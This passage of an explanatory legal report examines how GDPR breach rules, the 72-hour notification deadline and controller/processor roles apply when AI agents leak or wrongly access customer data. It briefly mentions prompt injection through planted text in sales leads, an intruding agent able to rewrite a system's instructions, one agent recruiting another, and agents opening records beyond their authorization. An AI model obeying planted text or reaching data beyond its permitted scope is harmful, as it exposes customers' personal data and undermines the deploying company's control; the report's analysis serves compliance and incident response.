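4. **Establish what the agent read and what left.** The tool log shows which records the agent opened. Email, browser and network logs show where data went. If they are incomplete, the company should treat every record the agent opened as possibly exposed.
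5. **Look for copies.** Customer data may remain in chat channels, exported files, test databases, the agent's memory or the model provider's logs. Outside recipients may have copies too, and the company should ask them to delete the data.

WorkOS followed a similar order. By the day after it closed its sales tool to the public, it had fixed the tool's login, replaced or cancelled the credentials for the connected services, and restricted access to all the internal tools it had built. It began notifying customers on November 2, before it knew who was responsible.

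Before restarting an agent, the company has to remove the cause of the incident. If planted text remains in a sales lead, the agent may read it again. An intruder may also have changed the agent's instructions. CodeWall's agent could have rewritten 95 of the instructions that controlled how Lilli behaved. Wharton therefore recommends checking after an incident whether anyone altered the model's behavior and whether staff need to verify its earlier answers.

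### Is it a personal data breach?

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure or access. The cause can be accidental or unlawful. The definition doesn't require an outside attacker, so an incident caused by a company's own agent can qualify.

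The table applies the definition to four possible incidents at the retailer.

| Incident | Personal data breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends Ben's order to Ana | Yes | Ana had no right to receive it |
| The agent deletes customers' orders by mistake | Yes | Accidental loss counts, even without a leak |
| Planted text makes the agent collect records, but a filter blocks the sending | Probably | A stranger caused access that nobody had authorized |
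| The agent opens Ben's record by mistake and nobody sees it | Unclear | It depends on what "unauthorized access" means for a company's own software |

There is a good case for treating the last incident as a breach, because the retailer authorized the agent to open only the records its tickets required, and Ben's wasn't one of them. Regulators apply this reasoning to employees. In November 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described health staff viewing medical records without a legitimate reason as unauthorized access, even though their logins allow it.

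The argument against calling this a breach is that no person learns anything from the agent's mistake, unlike when an employee reads a neighbor's medical record. The credential also allowed the query, so it's debatable whether any security measure failed. On this view, the retailer hasn't had a breach, though it may have broken the GDPR's separate rule against using more data than necessary.

The argument for a breach is stronger if the agent got past a limit the company had set, such as a rule restricting it to the ticket's customer. Where the agent's model runs also matters. Sending Ben's record to a model provider would probably not be an unauthorized disclosure by itself if the provider handles data for the retailer under a proper contract, but it probably would be if an employee had connected a personal AI account without permission.

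Under Article 33, a company must document a breach but doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. The retailer could therefore record the opening of Ben's file as a minor breach without deciding the harder legal question, and would probably not have to report it.

### When the 72 hours begin

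Article 33 gives a company 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, where feasible. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company may first briefly investigate whether a breach has happened.

Suppose a volume alert goes off at the retailer at 9 a.m. on Friday. At 11 a.m., an engineer confirms that the agent has emailed customer records to a stranger. The retailer then has until 11 a.m. on Monday to report the breach, because weekends count. If it still doesn't know how many customers the breach affected, it can report what it knows and send the rest later.

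Agents make it less certain when the reporting deadline starts to run. An alert might go off at 2 a.m. on Friday and stay unread until Monday, or the agent might note in its transcript that it used the wrong address. Article 33 of the GDPR doesn't specify whether a company is aware of something that only its software has recorded. Awareness seems to require a person who can judge the evidence, but a company that ignored its alerts could hardly use this as an excuse, because the GDPR also requires suitable security measures. The safest approach is to count from the alert.

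A supplier that handles data for a company must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. In the Board's view, the company becomes aware of the breach when the supplier tells it, so someone has to watch the address where such messages arrive. Services Australia's staff took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, almost half the time the GDPR allows.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach may change. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on a proposal called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would give companies more time to report breaches and create a single reporting point in each member state, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The European Parliament still had to adopt a position before negotiations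 could begin, so the 72-hour deadline remained in force.

### Proposals from Washington State and data protection regulators

Washington State's attorney general has asked lawmakers to require businesses and organizations that use AI to tell residents if an AI agent gains access to their personal information without authorization. The attorney general's office made the recommendation in its annual data breach report on November 9, 2026, according to the legal news service Law360 (Riley, 2026).

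The proposal could cover incidents that Washington's current law may miss. *AG report*, a 2024 release from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, describes a breach as an unauthorized acquisition of data. An agent that opens a record without keeping a copy has accessed it, but it's debatable whether anyone has acquired it. Under current law, companies have 30 days after discovering a breach to notify consumers. They don't have to notify the attorney general if the breach affects fewer than 500 residents.

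The new rule's effect would also depend on which data it covers. The Washington State Attorney General's Office says that personal information under the breach law includes a name combined with data such as a Social Security number or a driver's license number. A name with a home address and a list of orders would probably not qualify, although the GDPR protects all of that. If lawmakers kept the current definition, the retailer's agent could open thousands of ordinary order records without triggering a notice.

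The UK's regulator, the ICO, has so far relied on existing law. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a statement of November 24, 2026, Malcolm (2026) said the ICO expects organizations that develop, deploy or integrate consumer-facing agents to build in privacy protection from the start and be able to show at any time how they comply with the law. He also warned that data access permissions that change as an agent works may create security risks, and that the ICO would act against companies that rush products to market without considering privacy.

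Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, announced no new duty to report breaches. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. Until then, a company has to work out how the existing rules apply to an agent that opens the wrong record.

The ICO also co-sponsored a resolution on agents at the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities that met in Brussels from November 16 to 18, 2026. LSDI's *GPA 2026* (2026) reports that more than 200 representatives from 80 countries took part in the closed sessions. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the resolution's main sponsor. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* (2026), the resolution stresses that data protection duties apply to agents and that human oversight is important. The resolution shows that many regulators agree on these principles,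 but resolutions of this kind don't create legal deadlines or penalties.

### Who is responsible

Under the GDPR, an organization's duties depend on what it does with personal data. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of its customer records, so it can't avoid responsibility by blaming its agent. The Spanish agency takes the same position in its guidance, according to Linklaters.

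| Organization | Usual role | Main duties after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying company, such as the retailer | Controller | Notify the regulator and, if the risk is high, the customers |
| Software vendor that hosts the agent or the CRM | Processor | Tell the deploying company, and answer for failures in its own security |
| Model developer that runs the model for the company | Usually a processor | The same as the software vendor |
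| Model developer whose model runs on the company's own computers | Often neither | None under the GDPR if it never handles the data |

These roles can change with each connection. Under the agency's guidance, a service that processes personal data for an agent is typically a processor. If the agent looks someone up in another organization's register, the exchange may be between two controllers. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) adds that responsibilities become harder to determine when an agent acts autonomously, and that the controller must document the data flows. The retailer should do this before an incident, so that it doesn't have only 72 hours to find out which suppliers hold its customers' data.

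Vendors and customers disagree most often about settings. ServiceNow said its agents were working as designed when one recruited another, and Salesforce called the email route in PipeLeak configuration-specific. By this reasoning, the customer is at fault for leaving a safeguard off. The customer can answer that the vendor chose an unsafe default and didn't explain it clearly. PocketOS had an even stronger argument, because its founder said the company didn't know what its token could do.

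The vendor and the retailer can both be responsible for the same leak. The GDPR requires controllers and processors to protect data, so a regulator could fault the vendor for its weak default and the retailer for never checking it. Under Article 82, a person who suffers damage can claim full compensation from any responsible controller or processor, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. A contract may limit what the vendor owes the retailer, but it can't take away the rights of the retailer's customers.

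The model developer's responsibility is less settled. A developer can argue that it supplies a general tool and doesn't decide which records the tool can access. Deploying companies can reply that they have no way to inspect or correct a model that doesn't follow its instructions. That reply doesn't excuse the retailer, which chose to give the model access to 2 million records, but it may support a claim against a developer whose model was less reliable than promised.

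A developer that runs agents for its own purposes has a much weaker defense. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents in the Medicare breach and in the posting of ChatGPT users' images, so it had no deploying company to blame. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was still responsible for the flaw in its website. Such cases also have no contract between the operator and the victim setting out who must notify whom, or how quickly, and the victim may learn of the access only if the operator decides to report it.
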